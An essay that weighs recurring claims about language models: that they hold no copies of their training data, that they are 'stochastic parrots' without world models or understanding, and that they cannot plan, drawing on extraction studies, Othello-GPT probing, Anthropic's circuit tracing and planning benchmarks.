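| OpenAI to the Patent Office: nobody can read a training page by studying the system or its outputs | Nobody can recover training text | The planted secrets of 2018; the GPT-2 extraction came later, but from a model that already existed | False when made |
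| OpenAI to the Patent Office: regenerating training data is overfitting | A model that does well on new text has not memorized | The random labels of 2016 and the planted secrets | False when made |
| OpenAI to the Patent Office: well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate" training data | Most output is not a copy | None against it | Not overturned |
| Google and OpenAI to the Copyright Office: the model contains or stores no copies | Nobody can recover training data from the weights | Extraction from GPT-2 in 2020 and from Stable Diffusion in January 2023 | False when made |
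| The same statement | The weights are not a "copy" in the legal sense | The same extraction results, which do not settle it | Disputed |

The verdict on OpenAI's remark about webpages applies only to passages. The researchers who studied GPT-2 collected whatever text the model produced, so they did not show that someone could choose a page and get all of it.

OpenAI's claim still stands because of qualifiers such as "generally", but "well-constructed" makes it hard to test. If GPT-2 was well constructed, the claim is about how often such a model reproduces its training data, and it is probably true. But if any system that memorizes counts as badly constructed, no evidence could count against the claim.

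A similar defense of the footnote, that a model overfits wherever it memorizes a passage, however well it does elsewhere, contradicts OpenAI's own comparison. The overfit program in that comparison could only repeat sentences it had heard, whereas GPT-2 wrote new text fluently and also recited some of its training text. And if a model can overfit one passage while doing well on everything else, its good performance on new text no longer assures an author that it hasn't memorized their work.

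The meaning of "copy" is harder to settle. The statements by Google and OpenAI are true if a copy has to be a separate file, as many computer users would assume. The News/Media Alliance pointed to a 2008 appeals court decision under which a medium embodies a work if someone can reproduce the work from it. That test doesn't depend on how the medium stores the work. Cooper and Grimmelmann likewise conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, and courts have since disagreed about this. AI researchers had themselves used the word "store". The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2020 paper on the ability of language models to "implicitly store and retrieve knowledge", and notes that researchers sometimes call this a model's "parametric" memory.

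## The claim that models are just autocomplete, 2020 to 2026

Some of the best-known critics of AI companies argued that text is all a model has, at a time when the companies were telling officials that models hold no text. The critics' argument began in linguistics with *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which objected to papers and press reports that credited language models such as Google's BERT with "understanding" language. The paper argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is.

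### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller define their terms narrowly. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker intends by it, which concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open. Understanding means working back from the form to the intention. A language model, in their sense, is a system trained only to predict strings of text.

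Their main argument is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. A may accept the reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because nothing in the messages connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

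Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that a vast amount of text might be enough. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that a system without meaning can only look up stored answers, and ignores the possibility that the system learns a general procedure.

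In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote mostly about problems with large language models such as their environmental cost, the prejudices in their training text, and the personal information they can output from it. The famous phrase comes from a passage about why machine text seems coherent. Readers, they wrote, imagine a person behind the words and work out what that person must have meant, but no intention to communicate lies behind the text, and it does not rest on "any model of the world" or of what the reader is thinking. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

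### How a claim about meaning became one about mechanism

The parrot passage makes two kinds of claim. "Without any reference to meaning" repeats the octopus argument about what training text leaves out. "Stitching together sequences" describes how the machine works, and neither paper looked inside a model to check it. The experiments they cited measured behavior. In one, BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers then added negated versions of the test items, so that cue words such as "not" no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. This is good evidence that BERT relied on cue words in that test, but little evidence of what other models can learn.

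People who repeated the slogan kept the description of the machine but dropped the definitions. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Others wrote of "spicy autocomplete", and the idea also appeared in policy debates and court cases. People who use such phrases may mean any of four things, for which the evidence is very different: that developers train models to predict text, that models only recombine stored word sequences, that models have no internal representation of what a text describes, or that models do not understand.

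### What a training task settles

Developers do train models to predict text, at least in pre-training, but this training scores only the probabilities a model assigns to the next token, not how it computes them. A model can learn to put "eight" after "three plus five equals" by memorizing that sentence or by adding, and both methods score equally well on it. Only adding works on sums that aren't in the training text, so researchers have to test a model on new problems or examine its internal computations to find out which method it has learned.

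Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake of inferring a deep mechanism from good predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law determines from the masses and the distance. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsense and differed in each of five samples. A comparison system that received the masses and positions directly recovered Newton's law. The original task probably didn't require the law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a network could continue each orbit from its shape, much as Kepler could before Newton.

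Post-training changes the task. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, which has had no post-training. The model continued the sentence in the style of a history book, inventing details about a resignation. Current chat models, which have had post-training, answer the question. Piper concludes that they are not simply next-token predictors. A reader objected in the comments that every language model still outputs probabilities for the next token and that post-training only shifts them.

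Both are partly right. A finished model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate how a document on the web would continue, because training has pushed them toward tokens that lead to rewarded answers. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes how the model produces output but not all of its training, so the verdict is "ambiguous". Piper goes too far in crediting almost all of AI's intelligent behavior to post-training. GPT-3, like GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had no post-training when OpenAI introduced it in 2020, yet it could do arithmetic that GPT-2 could not.

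### Recombining stored sequences

GPT-3's arithmetic was early evidence against the claim that models only recombine word sequences from their training data. In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller had asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". None of its five attempts gave eight, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Weeks before they presented the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions in a test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums, in two common formats, and found 17. If the model had only been stitching together stored sequences, it should have failed on nearly all the others, so the recombination claim, as a universal account of how models work, was already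 false when it was made.

By 2026, the evidence against the claim included new mathematical results. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had that month disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

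On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

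No training text contained these results, because nobody had them. Whether the models only recombined pieces of that text, as a defender of the parrot view could argue, depends on how big the pieces are. If they are single words and symbols, every human proof is a recombination too, and the claim is trivial. If they are passages long enough to contain the argument, the training text didn't have them. If they are known techniques, mathematicians reuse those too, and most of the work of finding a proof is choosing and adapting the right ones. Some of what the models construct also seems to be new. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years,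 said the proof contains a completely new construction.

"Haphazardly" is even harder to defend. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a shorter version of the Riemann proof with 76,000 lines. If each line independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. A system with a proof checker can retry lines that fail, which improves those odds. But the checker only rejects invalid steps, so the system still has to find which of the countless valid steps lead toward the theorem.

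The proofs are weaker evidence about what text prediction can do alone, because the models had post-training and people were involved. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### The board inside Othello-GPT

A system might calculate well without internally representing what its text is about. Whether a language model lacks "any model of the world" depends on what counts as a model. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines one as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, a working definition that interpretability researchers have come to share. Nobody can write down that hidden state in full for ordinary text, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose a board game for *Emergent World Representations*,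 where a short program can compute it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Because a disc can change color many times, a list of the moves doesn't directly show which squares are black.

Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On games it could not have seen, that copy made an illegal choice 0.02% of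 the time, so it had learned the kind of general procedure that the octopus argument left out.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using probes, small separate programs that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds up the activity, was poor at telling black, white and empty squares apart. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got 98% of squares right. But *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the concern that a probe that powerful might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely settled the matter by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

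| Probe | Labels | Network | Best accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 74.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 98.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 79.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Untrained | 37.0% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Trained | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |

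Exclusive-or also explains the difference between the two linear probes on the trained network. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A linear probe is in effect a single-layer perceptron, so it cannot combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is to work out the colour. It can read "mine" and "yours" because the network has already computed them.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board. They changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different color, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted each missed legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the board into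 positions that no legal game can reach, so no stored game could have supplied the right moves. The average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity.

### How good is the board?

Critics accept most of these measurements but dispute how much of a world model the network has. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further on small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that represents the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pre-trained transformer (the type of network behind GPT models) scored 0.70, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its boards often had wrong squares but still gave the right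 set of legal moves. They concluded that the network often recovers only "enough of" the board to find those moves.

Other researchers examined the network's internals and found what Vafa and colleagues describe as bags of heuristics. For instance, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule is often right, and other rules correct its errors. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are left.

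*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also found that Othello-GPT is weakest late in the game, with the probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1% near the end. But illegal moves can sometimes be detected from the network's internal activity. Given one legal and one illegal move at random, a detector that used only how far the activity jumped from move to move picked the illegal one about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues also cite a worse earlier result for a version trained on only about 140,000 championship games. That version could treat a move as legal after one sequence and as illegal after another that led to the same board, and it produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones.

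These results are evidence against the network having a complete and reliable model of the game. The editing experiments still show that it uses some representation of the board, even if a patchy one, because a network without one would not have changed its moves to fit the edited board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven other language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

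Evidence from ordinary language is harder to interpret. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites research that found linear representations of geographic location and calendar time in Llama 2. But much of what a probe finds may be predictable from the input, as when the spelling of a place name hints at the country. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. It then reexamines the well-known claims that models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. The input text largely explained some of these results, but the Othello result held up, with a score of 0.99 that was 92% of the way from floor to ceiling.

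### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known study of the inside of a commercial language model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence that began "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have simply associated the two city names, as autocomplete would. It could also have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, although "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

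To find out, they built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. It was made of components called features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. They then traced how the features raised or lowered one another's activity on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with others that promote naming a capital, raised the probability of "Austin". The trace also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the shortcut and the two-step route in parallel.

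Tracing a stand-in model could be misleading, so the researchers intervened in the original model. They suppressed its Texas features and inserted California features recorded on a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that change, because Dallas was still in the prompt, so the answer depended at least partly on the intermediate step of identifying the state.

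The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples, including one in which the model planned rhymes in advance, from these successes. The study therefore cannot show how often the model reasons in steps, but it does refute the claim that a language model never does anything between reading the words and choosing the next one.

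The verdict is again "ambiguous" for the claim that models have no internal representation of what a text describes. The claim is false if a representation is any internal state that tracks the subject of the text and affects the output. If a representation must be a coherent model that carries over to new tasks, the orbit and Othello results support the claim for those small networks, but the question remains open for large ones.

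### What remains of the argument about understanding

The octopus argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, does not cover most of the products people now use. They wrote that their arguments "do not apply" to systems that also train on material such as reading-comprehension tests, which specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They allowed that photographs or records of interaction could connect words with the world to some degree, and that the tests programmers write for their code could give a model some access to what the code does. Many current models train on images, on people's ratings of answers and on whether their code runs. Anyone who uses the octopus argument against ChatGPT would also need to argue that this training is not enough for a model to learn meaning.

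For a model that has seen only text, the question is still open. Othello-GPT recovered a board that never appeared in its training data, so a model can learn something that is absent from its data. Bender and Koller had already addressed this kind of evidence in 2020. They accepted that neural networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but denied that these internal states are meanings, because nothing connects them to things outside language. Nothing connects Othello-GPT's board to real discs either. A list of Othello moves also determines the whole position, whereas a text leaves most of the world undetermined.

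But it is unclear what evidence Bender and Koller would accept against their claim. They considered translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translated examples, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, no performance can refute the claim, and it becomes a matter of definition.

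Other definitions of understanding give other answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) judges understanding by whether a system has an internal model of its subject, with principles that link the two, and uses Othello-GPT as a favorable example. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from the Othello results in 2023 that language models build world models and, with some qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means using a learned representation within its domain. It adds that a system can reason well with a map it has acquired and still lack a particular way of making another. People who know all the evidence still disagree, so the claim that "language models do not understand" is disputed.

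Margaret Mitchell, one of the people behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", has since narrowed it. Bender (2022), a set of slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists Mitchell as a collaborator, although the published paper lists a "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In a later blog post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell applies the phrase only to language models, not to the larger AI systems built around them. Mitchell also writes that the models are not designed to play text back word for word, but "parrot smaller spans" of it that are likely to come next. This is easier to defend than the claim that models stitch together observed sequences, but it no longer rules out much if a span can be as short as one token. Mitchell's main concern is that people hear fluent language and infer a humanlike mind, a mistake they can make whatever mechanism produces the language.

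*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organization being accountable for its truth. This argument doesn't depend on how models work internally. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Responsibility for the error would have been the same even if the software had an internal representation of what the phrase meant.

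## The claim that language models cannot plan, 2022 to 2026

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The claim that language models cannot plan is easier to test than the claim that they do not understand, because a program can check whether a plan works. But people have used "cannot plan" to make two different claims. One is that models fail at planning problems. The other is that a system producing one token at a time cannot look ahead, however it is trained. Test scores are direct evidence about the first claim, while the second rests on arguments about how models work.

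### A problem with four blocks

Blocksworld is a standard exercise for planning programs. A hand moves colored blocks one at a time, and it can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) give an example in *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models. A red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps:

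1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange block.
2. Put the yellow block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red block.

GPT-4 received the rules in plain English and one solved example, and produced a six-step plan. After putting down the yellow block, it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table. The plan still counted as correct because it broke no rule and reached the goal.

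Now suppose the goal also requires the blue block to be on top of the orange one. Following the four-step plan would be a mistake, because it leaves the blue block at the bottom of a tower, under the red and orange ones. The planner has to take the red block off the blue one first, which was unnecessary in the easier problem. Whether an early move is good depends on what must happen several steps later, so planning is a natural test of looking ahead.

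PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 about delivering packages by truck and plane. It asks models for plans and also tests related skills, such as predicting the result of a series of moves or replanning after an unexpected change. Software generates the problems and checks the answers. The researchers wanted to avoid human graders, who often accept a plausible plan, such as one for a wedding, without checking whether it would work.

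### From GPT-3 to o1

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) presented a first version of the PlanBench tests, from the same group at Arizona State University. Its text made a narrower claim than its title, that simple planning tasks were "far beyond the current capabilities" of such models. The models tested were GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, and an open model called BLOOM.

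Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 solved 6 of 600 Blocksworld problems and GPT-4 about a third. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) solved theirs.

They then renamed the actions and conditions. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. The rules have the same structure in all three versions, so all three are equally easy for a planning program. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved when asked directly for a plan. Each figure is the better of two results, with and without a solved example.

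| Model | Year of test | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2023 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 210 | 26 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 376 | 21 | no result |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The renaming controls for familiarity. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona group, explained the idea in an essay for Communications of the ACM with the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Similarly, the web has plenty of text about stacking blocks, and a model may be adapting that text instead of working from the rules. GPT-4 solved 210 problems before the renaming and 26 after it, which is strong evidence that its score depended heavily on familiar words.

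It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not plan at all. Misleading names remove useful cues, but they may also add difficulty of their own, and the 50 people saw only the ordinary version, so their score doesn't show how hard the renamed one is. The Arizona group answered this objection well by giving GPT-4 the translation from the new names back to the old ones. GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the problems. Language models are good at translating, so one that could also plan should have regained most of the lost score.

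With feedback from a checking program on what was wrong with its plans, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had failed at first, after fewer than four rounds on average. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only 5 of 50 this way.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had tested it for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). It solved nearly all the ordinary problems and more than a third of those with random names, while earlier models had all solved less than 5% of those with misleading names. But it solved just under 24% of 110 larger problems that need at least 20 steps. Given 100 impossible problems, it recognized 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. It cost $42 per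 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. A planning program called Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

### Language models against planning programs

Progress over the next year was uneven. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* reported that the two best models tested, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, each solved 63.4% of the tasks and struggled in the more complex domains. That November, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published a much harder comparison, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later extended to Google's 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

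They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while theirs had up to 477. Each model got one attempt and no tools. The planning programs included LAMA, the usual baseline in this research, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. They had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per problem. The numbers in the table are out of 360.

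| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 therefore matched LAMA on problems with ordinary names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the competition winner. Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while LAMA solved only 15. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA 34. The models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. One could call this recalling a method rather than searching for a plan,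 though the model still had to apply it to a new arrangement without making an illegal move.

Replacing the names in a planning problem with random ones still lowers models' scores, but by less than it used to. DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer problems with random names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Renaming is also an imperfect control, because a model can recognize a familiar puzzle from its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight renamed domains and never the other four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen far more in the domains it did not recognize. It fell from 141 solved problems to 134 in those domains, and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did recognize.

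The planning programs still have some advantages. They use a tiny fraction of the energy that language models do, and some can guarantee a shortest plan, whereas this comparison accepted any valid plan. The original complaint also still applies to cheaper and older models. *PDDLCoder* (2026) found that models asked to reason step by step still had trouble producing workable plans for complex problems. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-4o solved 23 of 40 problems when asked directly and 31 when told to reason step by step. Most failures across the models tested came from actions whose conditions were not met, such as picking up a block with another on top.

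Competition problems leave out much of what planning involves elsewhere, such as finding out which actions are possible and reacting when one fails. Agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as a code editor, have to do both. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) called the rush to build agents "particularly concerning", on the grounds that acting without being able to plan is likely to cause problems. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Like people doing such tasks, they usually get feedback as they work, including error messages and test results, so their success is evidence of what models can do with feedback, not of whether they can plan everything in advance.

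### The argument from constant time

Kambhampati and colleagues also pointed out that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. No procedure can always determine in a finite time whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yet a model asked this starts its "yes" or "no" as quickly as it would for a question about the weather. They concluded that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

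This is a good argument about a model that must answer at once. But a model that can write before it answers does another round of computation with every token and can read back what it has written, so it can spend more time on an answer even though the time per token stays constant. In a footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues replied that prompting a model to reason step by step changes the original question. But reasoning models write out the steps without such a prompt, and they write more of them when a problem is hard. o1-preview wrote more, up to a point, on problems with longer solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more when the names were random.

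### The argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different argument in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington in January 2024. LeCun (2024) wrote that language models are "doomed" because their errors compound. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If this probability is the same for every token, the errors are independent and the model can never recover, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

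P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and an answer of n = 500 tokens, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 0.7%. Halving e to 0.005 raises that chance to 8%, but it falls back to about 0.7% at 1,000 tokens. The blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out in its summary of the argument that halving the error rate therefore only doubles the length of answer a model can manage. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. On another slide, headed "no planning!", he cited the Arizona group's 2022 paper, using a result about GPT-3 and its contemporaries to support a claim about every autoregressive model.

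The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. One of them is that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" two months later on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If a model makes no errors on half of all problems and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half, the average is still 1%, but about half of its 500-token answers are correct rather than 0.7%. Errors are likely to cluster in this way if a model can solve some kinds of problem and not others.

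The assumption that a model cannot recover matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, after going wrong, a 10% chance at each further token of getting back on track. The proportion of time it spends on track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer gets. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) rightly says that if a model of recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's algebra is still valid but does not describe the systems people run.

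In early 2024, good evidence supported LeCun's assumption. Kambhampati and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to color the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a color. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colorings and ended on wrong ones. The researchers saw no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included "corrections data" as well as correct text. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes a similar obstacle, that nobody was likely to write out enough corrections of models' mistakes.

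Developers got around this by having models attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that ended correctly, including those in which the model had made a mistake and fixed it. People did not have to write the corrections. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reported that models made better plans when they criticized their own work, even on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

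Compounding errors still limit models on tasks where they cannot recover from a mistake. A checking program rejects a plan if a single step is illegal, so a model cannot repair an illegal move later in the same plan. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. To have an even chance of completing that many steps without an error, it would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 per step, and a lower rate per token, since each step takes several tokens. That plan was the longest of many attempts and so a favorable case, but several others had more than 200 steps. The formula allows such plans if the error rate is low enough, and developers have been able to lower it.

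On the podcast, LeCun also made a fallback argument that does not depend on the formula. He said a model can plan if developers train it on that kind of plan, but in situations it has never encountered it can only "regurgitate the template". The new competition problems with random names come close to testing this claim. The Blocksworld recipe fits his description fairly well. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 134 of 180 problems in the four domains it did not identify, so if it was using templates, it was using them well beyond the situations it had seen.

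### Looking ahead within a line of verse

Long written reasoning lets a model plan in writing. To find out whether it can also look ahead before it writes anything, researchers have to examine its internal activity. The best-known evidence comes from the 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that also traced how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

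A model could write a rhyming second line by improvising until the last word and then finding a rhyme that fits, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing toward it. The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line ending in "the garden's green". The words before the rhyme also changed, as expected if the model was writing toward a word it had already chosen.

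The architecture allows planning. A model outputs one token at a time, but it can use its internal activity at each position when it computes later tokens. Training also adjusts the activity at early positions according to how well the model predicts later tokens. The model can therefore prepare something at the line break that will be useful only seven words later.

The experiment refutes the claim that such a system can never look ahead, but it covers only one model looking ahead one short line. Similar interventions at the line break influenced the last word in about 70% of the 25 poems tested. A rhyme also needs only one word chosen in advance, whereas a Blocksworld plan needs many steps, each depending on the one before.

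Other research suggests that models do not always learn to look ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models so that later tokens could not shape the computation at earlier positions. This should hurt performance if a model normally sacrifices some accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. Performance clearly fell on an artificial task. On ordinary text, small models lost little, which suggests that the computation that helped them predict the next token was mostly the same computation that helped with later ones. Preparation specifically for later tokens increased with model size.

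*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a task on which models do not learn to look ahead. The model is given a map of several roads leading out from a central point and must write the route to a given destination. The roads don't branch, so the only choice is the first turn. Because the model sees the correct first turn during training, it can get nearly every token right by reading off the next point on the road. It never learns to choose the road, so when tested it picks one at random. Models did learn the task when they were trained to write the route backward, from the destination to the center. Their output was still generated one token at a time, so the earlier failure came from what they had learned in training, not from generating text that way.

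### Where Kambhampati and LeCun stand now

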